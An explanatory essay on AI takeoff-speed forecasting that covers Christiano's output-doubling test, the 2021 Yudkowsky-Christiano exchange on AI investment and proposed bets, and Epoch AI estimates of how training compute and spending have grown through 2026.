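# How growth in AI training spending and compute changes forecasts of takeoff speed

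## What "fast" and "gradual" takeoff mean

In AI forecasting, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from limited economic impact to far exceeding human capability or driving explosive growth. Forecasters who expect a takeoff disagree about how large AI's impact will be in the last few years before it transforms the economy. On the fast-takeoff view, that impact will be small compared with what follows, and the transition will be abrupt. On the gradual-takeoff view, which many writers call "slow takeoff", AI will already attract enormous investment and visibly change the economy years before the most powerful systems exist. The dispute goes back to a 2008 exchange of blog posts between the economist Robin Hanson, who expected gradual change, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected a sudden jump. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later collected the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky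 AI-Foom Debate eBook*.

### The output-doubling test

Words like "small" and "abrupt" are hard to argue about without numbers. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who argued for the gradualist side, supplied them in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He predicted that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Takeoff is gradual if the four-year doubling comes first, and fast otherwise. The four years must end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise the test would be trivial, because in a growing economy output at least doubles over any four-year interval that contains a one-year doubling.

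Output that doubles every T years grows at a yearly rate of 2^(1/T) − 1. According to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, world output now doubles about every 25 years, or a little under 3% growth a year. A four-year doubling needs about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling needs 100%. Christiano therefore predicts that the world economy will spend some years growing at a rate it has never reached in modern times before moving to a rate about five times as high.

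He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because it is easier to build. He also argues that the slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect on growth and military power. Together, these claims imply that AI will have enormous effects before it has even larger ones, probably years before.

Yudkowsky answered the essay line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript in which the two also argue about investment. He mainly expected economic growth of about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds, with no period of explosive growth that people live through. He was willing to use Christiano's test only if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as the first one-year doubling, and in that case he was confident that no four-year doubling would come before it. He argued that world output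 returns to its trend after a disturbance, and that it would keep doing so until an AI became capable enough to break the trend entirely.

Yudkowsky mostly agrees with the first step of Christiano's argument, that someone looking back will always find a precursor, but he denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. His main example is chimpanzees, which share nearly all of the human brain's design but have almost none of the human effect on the planet. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or toolmaking, so a small change could unlock a great deal that nobody had been trying to unlock, whereas AI developers will be trying to make every version useful. Yudkowsky replied that the chimpanzee case still proves that a modest change to a mind can open many domains at once. After reviewing the exchange, Alexander concluded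 that the analogy deserves little weight. That seems right, though Yudkowsky's claim about AI could still have other support.

World history gives a rough idea of how unusual a fast takeoff would be. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for times when gross world product doubled in some number of years without having already doubled over a period four times as long. It found only one fairly clear case, between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, and a likely one in the millennia before that. The Industrial Revolution counts as gradual by this test. These findings favor Christiano's view as a starting point, but only moderately, because estimates of prehistoric output are very uncertain and all of the later cases come from economies that ran on human labor, a condition Yudkowsky expects to end.

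Steady progress in AI can also fail the test, a defect that matters for everything built on it. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises this objection, and a reply beneath it, evidently by Christiano since the writer discusses the 2018 forecast as his own, works through a simple case. In this case, AI substitutes perfectly for people, so world output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year. Once AI output reaches 1, the total is 2, and a year later it is 4, which is the first one-year doubling. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01. The total therefore almost doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so this takeoff barely qualifies as gradual.

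If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling of the total begins when AI output is 0.5 and takes the total from 1.5 to 3. The total grew by only about half over the preceding four years, so the test classifies this as a fast takeoff, even though the curve is as smooth as before.

In the same reply, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own test, from 30% to somewhere between 40% and 50%. He put nearly all of that on worlds close to the boundary, and less than 10% on a jump that comes more or less from nowhere. He also gave reasons why the real world might be slower than the toy model, including that people and AI systems complement each other and that factories and computers take time to build. So "fast takeoff" on the doubling test covers two different futures. In one, AI grows very rapidly for years, but slightly too fast to count as gradual.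 The other is Yudkowsky's, in which the economy looks normal until the end. Evidence against Yudkowsky's future may not make the first any less likely.

### How fast "slow" is

People usually call the gradual view "slow" takeoff, a label that misleads many readers. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. Christiano's scenario would be moderate on that scale. In it, the world economy grows almost seven times as fast as it does now, and then faster.

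Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, makes the same point with a different measure in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technologies such as batteries and spacecraft would make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of science. On the fast view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes, then delivers centuries of invention within months, weeks or days. On the "slow" view, the feedback loop also needs machines that build chips, power plants and the rest of AI's physical base, so progress accelerates more gradually and has visible effects earlier. Even so, she expects an unrecognizable world within years. People who think AI will add half a percentage point to growth expect no takeoff.

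A gradual takeoff might even end at an earlier date than a sudden one. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Raemon points out that when each generation of AI is useful, people use it to develop the next one, whereas in a sudden takeoff AI contributes little to its own development until late. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp".

### Takeoff speed and timelines

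A timeline is a forecast of when a given capability arrives. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists half a dozen milestones that people use the word for, from AI taking over AI research to human extinction, so a timeline is ambiguous unless the forecaster names the milestone. Takeoff speed is a separate question, since either a short or a long timeline can go with either a fast or a gradual takeoff.

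- **Soon and fast.** Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and give a 35–65% chance that AI outdoes top experts at virtually everything before 2028.
- **Soon and gradual.** Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about extinction expect human-level AI within a few years but think it will take very long to change the physical world.
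- **Late and fast.** Alexander describes a future in which AI yields useful toys and narrow specialists for decades, until someone finds the missing ingredient and a new kind of system appears at once.
- **Late and gradual.** Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* sketches a world in which AI research becomes fully automated only in 2045, with AI long since woven into the economy and a slower takeoff afterwards.

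Forecasters disagree about whether early arrival makes a fast takeoff more or less likely. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement for OpenAI, Altman (2023) argued that short timelines favor a slower takeoff because the world will have built up less spare computing hardware for a new system to exploit. Cotra and the research organization Forethought instead expect short timelines to go with a faster takeoff.

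Forecasters also assign probability to more than one outcome. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil has a median date of 2040 for full automation but still gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029. Christiano's own timeline is now short. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that he gives a one-in-three chance, on the current path, to superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. World output has not come close to doubling in any recent four-year period, so if that scenario happened and output then promptly doubled in one year, the takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's test for slow takeoff.

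### Measures of compute and cost

World output is a late indicator because, on either view, AI noticeably changes it only near the end. Forecasters who want earlier evidence look at the computation and money that go into AI.

A training run is one continuous process of fitting a model to data, after which people can use the model. Its size is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For example, OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A standard approximation is six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 3 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3.

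The training cost also depends on the speed and price of the hardware. If a chip sustains 30 trillion operations a second and rents for $1.50 an hour, training GPT-3 on that one chip would take nearly three million hours, or more than 300 years. The computing would cost about $4.4 million, regardless of how many chips shared the work. Salaries, failed attempts and smaller experiments add to the cost, which is one reason published figures for the same model can differ several-fold.

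Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips and data centers, and it can be far larger than the cost of any single training run. If a company buys $100 million of chips, expects them to last four years and uses them all for one month-long run, its capital expenditure is $100 million, but the run's share is one forty-eighth of that, about $2 million, before electricity and staff. Amortized training costs count hardware this way. The rest of the $100 million goes toward other runs and serving customers, so capital expenditure can jump without an equal jump in the size of training runs.

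An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. GPT-3 had roughly a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, or two orders of magnitude more. Training compute and spending have since grown so much that orders of magnitude are the natural unit for both.

### Updating on evidence

How far an observation should move someone between two hypotheses depends on how probable each hypothesis made it. The odds form of Bayes' rule states this exactly:

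posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of the first hypothesis divided by the probability of the second, before the observation. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

A gardener finds an unlabelled packet of tulip bulbs. It came either from shop A, where nine bulbs in ten flower red, or from shop B, where three in ten do. The gardener buys from B twice as often, so the prior odds of A to B are 1:2, or 33% for A. The first bulb flowers red. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3, or 3, so the odds become 3:2, or 60% for A. A second red flower makes them 9:2, or 82%. If the third flower is some other color, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.7, and the odds drop to 9:14, or about 39%.

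A red flower makes shop B less probable, even though it is consistent with B, because red was more probable under A. Green leaves are consistent with both shops, but their likelihood ratio is 1, so they change nothing, however many the gardener counts. The multiplication also assumes that each observation is new. If the gardener sees a red tulip and then a neighbor's photograph of the same tulip, multiplying by 3 twice would be a mistake.

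## What each view predicted about AI investment

To apply Bayes' rule to AI spending, a forecaster needs to know how likely the spending was under each view, as judged before it happened. Asking people afterwards is unreliable, because most can find a way to have expected whatever occurred. The best early record of these predictions is a conversation between Yudkowsky and Christiano on September 14 and 15, 2021. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published it on November 22 (MIRI 2021), about a year before the release of ChatGPT. The two discussed the subject again several times that autumn, with Cotra and others. Their figures for AI investment are rough, because they typed them into a chat, often with a "maybe" attached, and neither wrote a formal forecast.

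### Why half the money should come first

Christiano's expectation about money rests on an argument in *Takeoff speeds*, which Yudkowsky quotes and attacks in Yudkowsky and Christiano. Suppose someone can raise $X to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, $X/2 would have bought a weaker AI that could still radically transform the world, and its builder would have made enormous profits for six months before the stronger one appeared. Someone would almost certainly have funded the weaker AI to earn those profits. Christiano makes the same argument about military power. A rival could have spent less money earlier, gained a large military advantage and used it to seize the later project.

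Applying the argument again to the $X/2 project gives a path for spending. If the final system costs $100 billion, somebody spends $50 billion six months before it, $25 billion a year before it and about $6 billion two years before it. These figures are only an illustration, because Christiano did not offer the six-month halving as an estimate. The argument does imply that the largest project comes after slightly smaller ones that already looked worth the money.

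Yudkowsky first objected to the idea that half the money buys something nearly as useful. In a nuclear pile, raising the neutron multiplication factor from 0.999 to 1.001 turns a reaction that dies out into one that grows without limit. If AI has a similar threshold, the $X/2 system may fall below it and earn little. He added that an AI able to transform the world quickly, despite official resistance, would already be close to dangerous self-improvement, so sensible operators would hold it back. He did not deny that a precursor might earn good money, but he wrote that everyone would still die even if a superhuman translator sold well for six months.

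The argument therefore convinces only people who already think that usefulness rises smoothly with spending, which is the point in dispute. It is still useful because it turns a claim about technology into a claim about spending, which outsiders can check years earlier.

### Christiano's figures

Christiano roughly estimated that in 2021 the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development and about $100 billion on computer hardware research and development. He expected both to become far larger before takeoff ended. He described Google alone spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, and chip manufacturing growing fast enough to bid up the prices of its inputs. He expected soaring company valuations to channel a significant fraction of world output into AI research, hardware research and new computing clusters. He was betting on something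 like trillions of dollars of investment across the industry, most of it made in the hope of future profit, though he thought revenue would probably be in the trillions as well.

A week later, on September 20 and 21, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed the cost of single projects. Christiano suggested that Google might invest $100 billion in training one model, and he thought this was only slightly more than somebody would eventually spend. He estimated about $10 trillion for the whole effort to build transformative AI, including chip manufacturing, research and data centers. He had already read Yudkowsky's guess that he would give that figure, so his estimate is not quite independent, though he said he often had that range in mind. He also expected computing hardware and software to make up 10–20% of GDP by the time AI systems took over the work of improving AI.

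In Christiano's account, heavy investment is both a sign and a cause of gradual progress. His example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Christiano guessed that DeepMind's Go programs ended up about ten years ahead of the earlier trend, but he thought this was possible because so few people had worked seriously on Go that a single programmer could set the record before a large lab entered the field. A newcomer to an industry that has already invested trillions cannot make such easy gains.

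For the same reason, how fast spending grows matters to him as well as its level. He conceded that his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if people went from having spent $100 billion in total on research and development to spending $1 trillion in a single year, because that would affect AI as a whole the way DeepMind's investment affected Go.

He attached no dates to these figures. In a sequel to the September conversations, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed how far the field was from them. Christiano thought that none of the deep-learning labs was close to paying for itself, and he was surprised that their research budgets did not exceed their economic value by even more. Yudkowsky regretted that Christiano's view could not yet be falsified, because he himself thought the world might end while most labs were still losing money.

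### Why Yudkowsky expected less

When Christiano described trillions of dollars of investment in AI, with revenue probably in the trillions too, Yudkowsky said that it sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, mainly because of regulation. He argued that investment can grow rapidly only if AI can earn huge profits, and that in most of the economy the obstacle to profit is getting permission. For example, designing a vaccine takes a day, but getting approval to sell it takes years. Aircraft are expensive mainly because of regulation, and the law prevents people from building houses. Yudkowsky thought that a somewhat clever AI would not remove these obstacles, and that an AI could transform the whole economy only if it were clever enough to overthrow governments. By then, on his view, the world would be about to end.

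He allowed for exceptions where regulators fail to act in time. Bitcoin had avoided regulators long enough to grow to a trillion dollars. He could also imagine a chatbot persuading hundreds of millions of people to give away much of their income, and investors then putting in comparable sums. He said this was not his main prediction.

Christiano answered that growth could begin with factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, power lines and everything that goes into a data center. Some countries might refuse to build these things, but he found it improbable that all of them would. Cotra added in the second conversation that huge gains could come from industries that regulators mostly leave alone and that do not deal directly with the public. Google was already using machine learning to share out work among its own chips. This seems to me a serious weakness in the regulatory argument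 as a forecast of investment, because

 a company needs no official's approval to use AI in its own research. Yudkowsky thought the chip example would soon run out of room for improvement, but he accepted that a much better coding model could be useful in many more places. He doubted that even ten times as many programmers would raise world output much, and said he could more easily be wrong about that.

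Yudkowsky also doubted that investors would see the opportunity in time. In September 2021, the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company, were causing sharp falls in financial markets, several weeks after he had first read about them. He argued that if traders react late even in markets that anyone can enter, nobody should count on investors to fund each weaker AI ahead of the stronger one. Christiano pointed out that the market as a whole had fallen only 1.5% since the previous Friday, and Yudkowsky answered that he meant the wider swings around Evergrande itself. His worry is reasonable, though the example is weak evidence for it. Christiano had agreed that this kind of rush, with money coming late and then all at once, would favor Yudkowsky's view.

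### One billion dollars before one hundred million

High total investment in AI does not guarantee that money goes to the key path to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a follow-up comment on September 15, Yudkowsky used this point to propose the most specific test in the exchange. He wrote that, on Christiano's view, nobody could spend $1 billion on computing for that path before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. The night before, he had proposed a similar test to Christiano, in which the decisive system had to be an obvious example of technology already earning trillions. Christiano agreed with that earlier version as a prediction, though he thought they could make it more precise.

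Suppose the world spends $1 trillion a year on AI, nearly all of it on one kind of model. One lab spends $1 billion on a different learning method and builds the decisive system. Nobody else has spent more than $20 million on that method. Total investment is as high as Christiano predicted, but he is wrong about what matters, because the winner spent at least fifty times as much on its method as anyone else. His prediction would have held if three rivals had each already spent $500 million on the same method.

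Yudkowsky thought that technology often advances through small projects outside the main areas of investment. The Wright brothers' airplane accounted for a tiny share of all spending on vehicles, and the first atomic pile for a tiny share of all military research. A team of about 15 people using Google's chips built AlphaGo while companies were investing billions in better software, and no similar team was trying to build the same thing. He thought a trillion dollars might likewise go into what looks like AI research while the decisive system is a weird prototype "off to one side". He could also imagine, with somewhat less confidence, that AGI would come from the heavily funded research itself.

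Christiano replied that the Wright brothers' airplane had to improve greatly before it mattered, and that flight became more like an industry as planes improved. The atomic bomb fits Yudkowsky's case better, and Christiano called it about the outer limit of what he found plausible. Even so, the Manhattan Project took years and cost tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending.

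In November, Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on more of the test's requirements. Christiano accepted that his view had something like a "load-bearing assumption" that the research leading to world-changing AI must be in the mainstream and not in a weird corner. By "mainstream" he meant well funded, though not necessarily profitable. The decisive method need not yet be the best way to do anything that people pay for, but speculative investment in it should already be far greater than investment in language models was in 2021. He estimated that language modeling was then three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the semiconductor industry. He said that a clear exception anywhere near transformative AI would falsify his worldview.

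The same conversation included a small test of the idea, a new program called EfficientZero that had learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky suggested that this might flatly refute Christiano's view as applied to current AI. An outside estimate then put the gain over DeepMind's earlier system at about fourfold, which Christiano considered close to the pace of previous years, and DeepMind published similar results almost immediately. Yudkowsky conceded the point. But Christiano had also said that a big jump would not have surprised him much, because few people were working on that benchmark. Yudkowsky answered that the research leading to AGI might be just as neglected when it happens.

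Nobody can apply the billion-dollar test with confidence until the decisive system exists, because nobody knows before then which path will lead to it. Observers can measure total investment and the largest training runs in the meantime, but neither rules out a neglected path.

### The bets they could not agree

Christiano wanted to settle the disagreement with bets and said he would bet on almost any quantity. His first specific proposal was a bet on revenue from Codex, OpenAI's new model for writing code. He expected that revenue to rise quickly to a level below $10 million a year and then double every year, reaching less than $320 million a year after five doublings. Yudkowsky said he should not be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leaped ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He offered to bet that revenue would not follow Christiano's curve.

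Christiano would not accept that, because he was no more surprised than Yudkowsky when a product failed to make money. A big upward jump would surprise him. They then looked for a way to score a smooth curve against a jumpy one but found none. Yudkowsky also worried that revenue was a poor measure of progress, since competition between coding models could keep earnings low even if the models became much more useful.

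They next considered betting on whether world output would grow 10% in a single year before the end of the world. Christiano thought this very likely, and Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to achieve. They discussed how to exclude a rebound from the pandemic, and Yudkowsky agreed that 10% growth clearly due to AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. The problem was that Christiano could collect as soon as such a year occurred, but Yudkowsky could never collect, because he would win only if the world ended first.

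In the second conversation, Christiano offered to bet on the sizes of industries, the price of computing and the size of the largest language model that people would train. Yudkowsky replied that he did not think he knew the numbers. For the next few years he would extend existing trends, as would Christiano and any other good forecaster. When both views predict the same trend, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the result favors neither view. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept describing people like him as surprised by events while refusing to say what would happen next. The complaint is fair, but neither of them can claim credit over the other for a forecast they shared.

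In the sequel, Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to usable odds on a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Yudkowsky suggested that a proof might come well before any large effect on the economy, and that this would fit his view better than Christiano's. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance to an automated proof before sustained world growth of 7% a year. Yudkowsky gave 40–65% to a proof before the end of the world, depending on how soon the world ended. The two figures are roughly comparable because Yudkowsky mostly expected the world to end before any such growth. On those numbers, a machine proof before such growth would favor his view by a factor of 1.2 to 2. Christiano also said that an early proof would not surprise him much, so it would be weak evidence.

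### What each ruled out

Both men expected training runs to become more expensive. Christiano said in the sequel that he expected a general increase in their size, and that Yudkowsky might well expect the same. Yudkowsky replied by asking why it wouldn't happen. But Christiano expected the most dramatic increases to stop. He said that a hundredfold increase is easy when it means spending $1 million, harder at $100 million, and at $10 billion will happen only for the most important tasks.

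Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how large investment in AGI would become. Yudkowsky said he would start to be surprised, though not extremely surprised, if AGI had attracted more investment by the end of the world than a single chip factory of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. He said that spending of more than $50 billion on a particular AGI project would start to be weak evidence for Christiano's view. At $10 trillion, he put the likelihood ratio at perhaps 20 in Christiano's favor, unless he was overestimating how strongly Christiano predicted it. Someone who began with even odds would then give Christiano's view a probability of about 95%. Yudkowsky stressed that his own model allowed for both figures, though Christiano's view predicted them more narrowly.

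In the sequel, Yudkowsky applied both thresholds to the cost of a single model, whereas Christiano's $10 trillion covered the entire effort, including chip factories. Christiano's figure for one model was about $100 billion. A company that spends $50 billion on data centers in a year has not crossed Yudkowsky's first threshold, because that money is not the cost of a single model.

Yudkowsky came closest to ruling out the combination of trillions invested and trillions earned, along with the four-year doubling of world output. He had little objection to large projects alone. In November Holden Karnofsky, another participant, asked whether a group with $1–10 million a year might overtake labs with more than $1 billion. Yudkowsky answered that this was possible in principle but probably not his leading scenario, because so many recent results had come from huge amounts of computing. He also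 mentioned that a colleague who broadly shared his view had bought shares in AI companies, which suggests the colleague was not certain that AI investment would stay small.

Christiano made firmer predictions about the order of events than about dates or amounts. He named several things that would count against his view, such as AI that could fully replace programmers while total investment in improving it was still small, or a DeepMind demonstration worth ten times what the company had spent on research. Because Christiano expected AI to grow to absurd levels quite fast, he also said that low growth in AI overall would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view, even though Yudkowsky did not predict it.

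If low growth is more probable on Yudkowsky's view than on Christiano's, then high growth is more probable on Christiano's, and seeing it is evidence for Christiano's view even though it is compatible with Yudkowsky's. The size of the update depends on the probability of low growth on Yudkowsky's view. Nobody wrote that number down in 2021, though Christiano later estimated the update himself.

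## How fast training compute and spending have grown

The training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them is rising about 3.5-fold a year. Both rates come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as of November 5, 2026. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that keeps large public databases on AI models, chips and data centers. Leading AI companies seldom disclose how much compute they used to train a model or what it cost, so comparing this growth with what Christiano and Yudkowsky expected requires outside estimates. Most of those estimates trace back to Epoch AI, and they often share the same underlying data.

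### Estimating one training run

If a developer has published a model's size and the amount of training data, as with GPT-3, an outsider can calculate how many operations training took. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, about two to pass the token forward through the network and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For some newer models, which use only part of their network for each token, only the parameters in use count. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, Epoch prefers this method when it has the necessary information, because the alternative usually requires guessing how efficiently the chips ran.

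The alternative starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is typically 30–50% for a large training run, because the chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a public estimate. Epoch AI puts it at 246 million H100-hours, equal to 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 51 days. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% utilization, the total is 246 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.4, or about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is about 5 × 10^26, which is close given how little xAI has published about the model. Reaching that figure in the same number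 of hours would require 57% utilization, or doing some of the work in a faster, lower-precision format.

The simplest cost estimate multiplies the hours by a rental price. At $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, Grok 4 cost about $490 million. Epoch AI also estimated the cost by adding electricity to the value that the hardware lost during the run, and the median was again $490 million. This agreement is a check only on the prices, because both calculations use the same 246 million hours. That number is based on vague public statements by xAI and an assumption about how far the company scaled up from Grok 3.

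Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, applied the depreciation method to 41 models, each among the ten largest of its time. They assumed that a chip loses about 28% of its value each year as better ones arrive. They estimated that the hardware used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the training run's share of that cost, plus energy, was only $40 million. Estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average, but Cottier and colleagues expected these to be too high because the big developers own their chips or negotiate private deals. Neither method counts salaries. For four models they examined more closely, pay for the developers' researchers and engineers, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of the total development cost.

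### How wrong the estimates can be

Epoch AI grades its estimates by their margin of error at 90% confidence. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 31. The estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run.

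Estimates of what it cost to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, vary widely because the uncertainties in each input multiply. Epoch AI estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range gives a cost of about $390 million. The cost would be $130 million if all three values were at the low end and nearly $1.2 billion if all three were at the high end. All three are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but even a range of roughly $200 million to $750 million is wide for one of the best-studied models with undisclosed training details.

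When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute it knows, then uses that curve to estimate the new model's compute. Epoch warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects performance, since that would be circular. The estimates are also poor evidence that compute has grown smoothly, because a smooth rise in test scores would make them rise smoothly even if actual compute had not.

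Growth rates are more reliable than the compute estimates for single models. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 some five years later, so compute grew 4.3-fold a year. If the Grok 4 estimate is three times too high, the rate falls to about 3.5-fold. An error that changes every estimate by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate.

A decline in what companies disclose is more worrying. Epoch AI noted in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) that data on closed models, whose developers keep the details private, had become limited after early 2025. The fivefold trend therefore describes the years up to 2025 much better than it does 2026.

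### The rates, and whether they fit together

That trend, for which Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold a year, is close to the longer-run one. Epoch AI found that training compute for notable models of all kinds grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, with an interval of 3.7 to 4.6. From February 2022 to May 2024 alone, the estimate was 4.4-fold, but the interval of 1.5 to 11.8 is too wide to rule out a moderate speed-up or slowdown around the release of ChatGPT.

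| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, largest language models | 5× | since 2020 | 4–6× |
| Training cost, current series | 3.5× | updated November 2026 | – |
| Training cost, Cottier and colleagues | 2.4× | 2016–2023 | 2.0–2.9× |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | since 2023 | – |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 | – |

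Growth in training compute should equal growth in spending multiplied by growth in compute per dollar. With current growth factors of 3.5 for spending and 1.49 for compute per dollar, compute should grow by a factor of 5.2, very close to the measured 5. However, the figures cover different periods, and 1.49 is an average of uneven growth. Epoch AI found almost no improvement in compute per dollar until the middle of 2024, then roughly a doubling as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending. The figures also agree partly because estimates of a model's cost and compute often start from the same chip-hours.

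The older figures fit less well. Cottier and colleagues found that costs grew 2.4-fold a year and assumed that performance per dollar improved 1.38-fold. Together these imply that compute grew only 3.3-fold a year, when it was growing a little over fourfold. Much of the gap probably comes from number formats. The 1.38 figure is for 32-bit arithmetic, but developers were moving to 16-bit, which is much faster on the same chip. Cottier and colleagues also had to guess at production costs for Google's own TPU chips. When they left out models that Google trained on TPUs, cost growth rose to about threefold a year, with an interval of 2.4 to 3.7. The current estimate of 3.5 falls inside that interval, so the two cost series are more consistent than they first appear.

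Chip sales grew much less steadily than training compute. They rose about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some sign of further slowing, but it is not statistically significant and may only be a lull between generations of Nvidia chips. The 2023 surge is the closest these data come to a late, sudden influx of money, which Christiano had agreed would favor Yudkowsky's view. It was well short of the case he had described, in which people spend ten times as much in one year as in all earlier years combined.

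### More chips, longer runs and better chips

A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. Epoch AI measured these three factors for 63 models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest of their time. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year (10th to 90th percentile: 1.50–1.91), training time 1.53-fold (1.37–1.71) and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold (1.36–1.48). Total compute for the same group grew 4.17-fold a year. The three rates multiply to only 3.65 because the records are incomplete and each rate comes from a somewhat different set of models. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Utilization may also have risen about 1.1-fold a year, but only 22 models had usable data.

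Developers used more chips and trained for longer, so chip-hours grew about 2.6-fold a year. If an hour on a leading chip costs about the same from one generation to the next, training costs should grow at that rate too, which is close to the 2.4-fold annual growth that Cottier and colleagues found from prices. So most of the increase in compute came from developers choosing to pay for more, which is what Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about. With the same number of chip-hours, faster chips would have increased compute by only about 40% a year.

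Epoch AI found that training time for large language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It estimated that runs longer than about nine months stop making sense, because a developer could do better by starting later with better chips and methods. If the trend continues, developers will reach that limit around 2027.

The computing power of the leading AI supercomputers has grown more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. The computing power of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, half of it from more chips and half from better ones, while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year. Cottier and colleagues had found that the purchase cost of hardware for the largest training runs grew 2.5-fold a year. One likely reason for the difference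 is that the biggest early systems, such as Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, mainly served scientific research, while companies training AI started with smaller machines and had to catch up.

### The largest run, the largest data center and total investment

xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Grok 4 followed five months later at about 5 × 10^26. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year from there, it would stand near 5 × 10^27 by the end of 2026. No public estimate is that high. Either the largest developers have trained such models without disclosing enough for outsiders to measure them, or growth has slowed.

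At least one company appears to have enough hardware for a training run much larger than Grok 4's. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI, as xAI has been called since it joined SpaceX. Epoch AI estimates that the site has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. At 40% utilization, it would perform about 5 × 10^25 operations a day, enough to repeat the whole training of Grok 4 in ten days or complete a run ten times as large in a little over three months. This is a rough upper bound, because the capacity estimate relies on manufacturers' specifications, which real performance can miss, and SpaceXAI has agreed to rent part of the site to Anthropic.

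The first Colossus was the leading system in March 2025, with 200,000 chips and hardware worth about $7 billion. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled about every seven months since Colossus opened in August 2024. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center now costs about $38 billion up front, far more than any training run is known to have cost.

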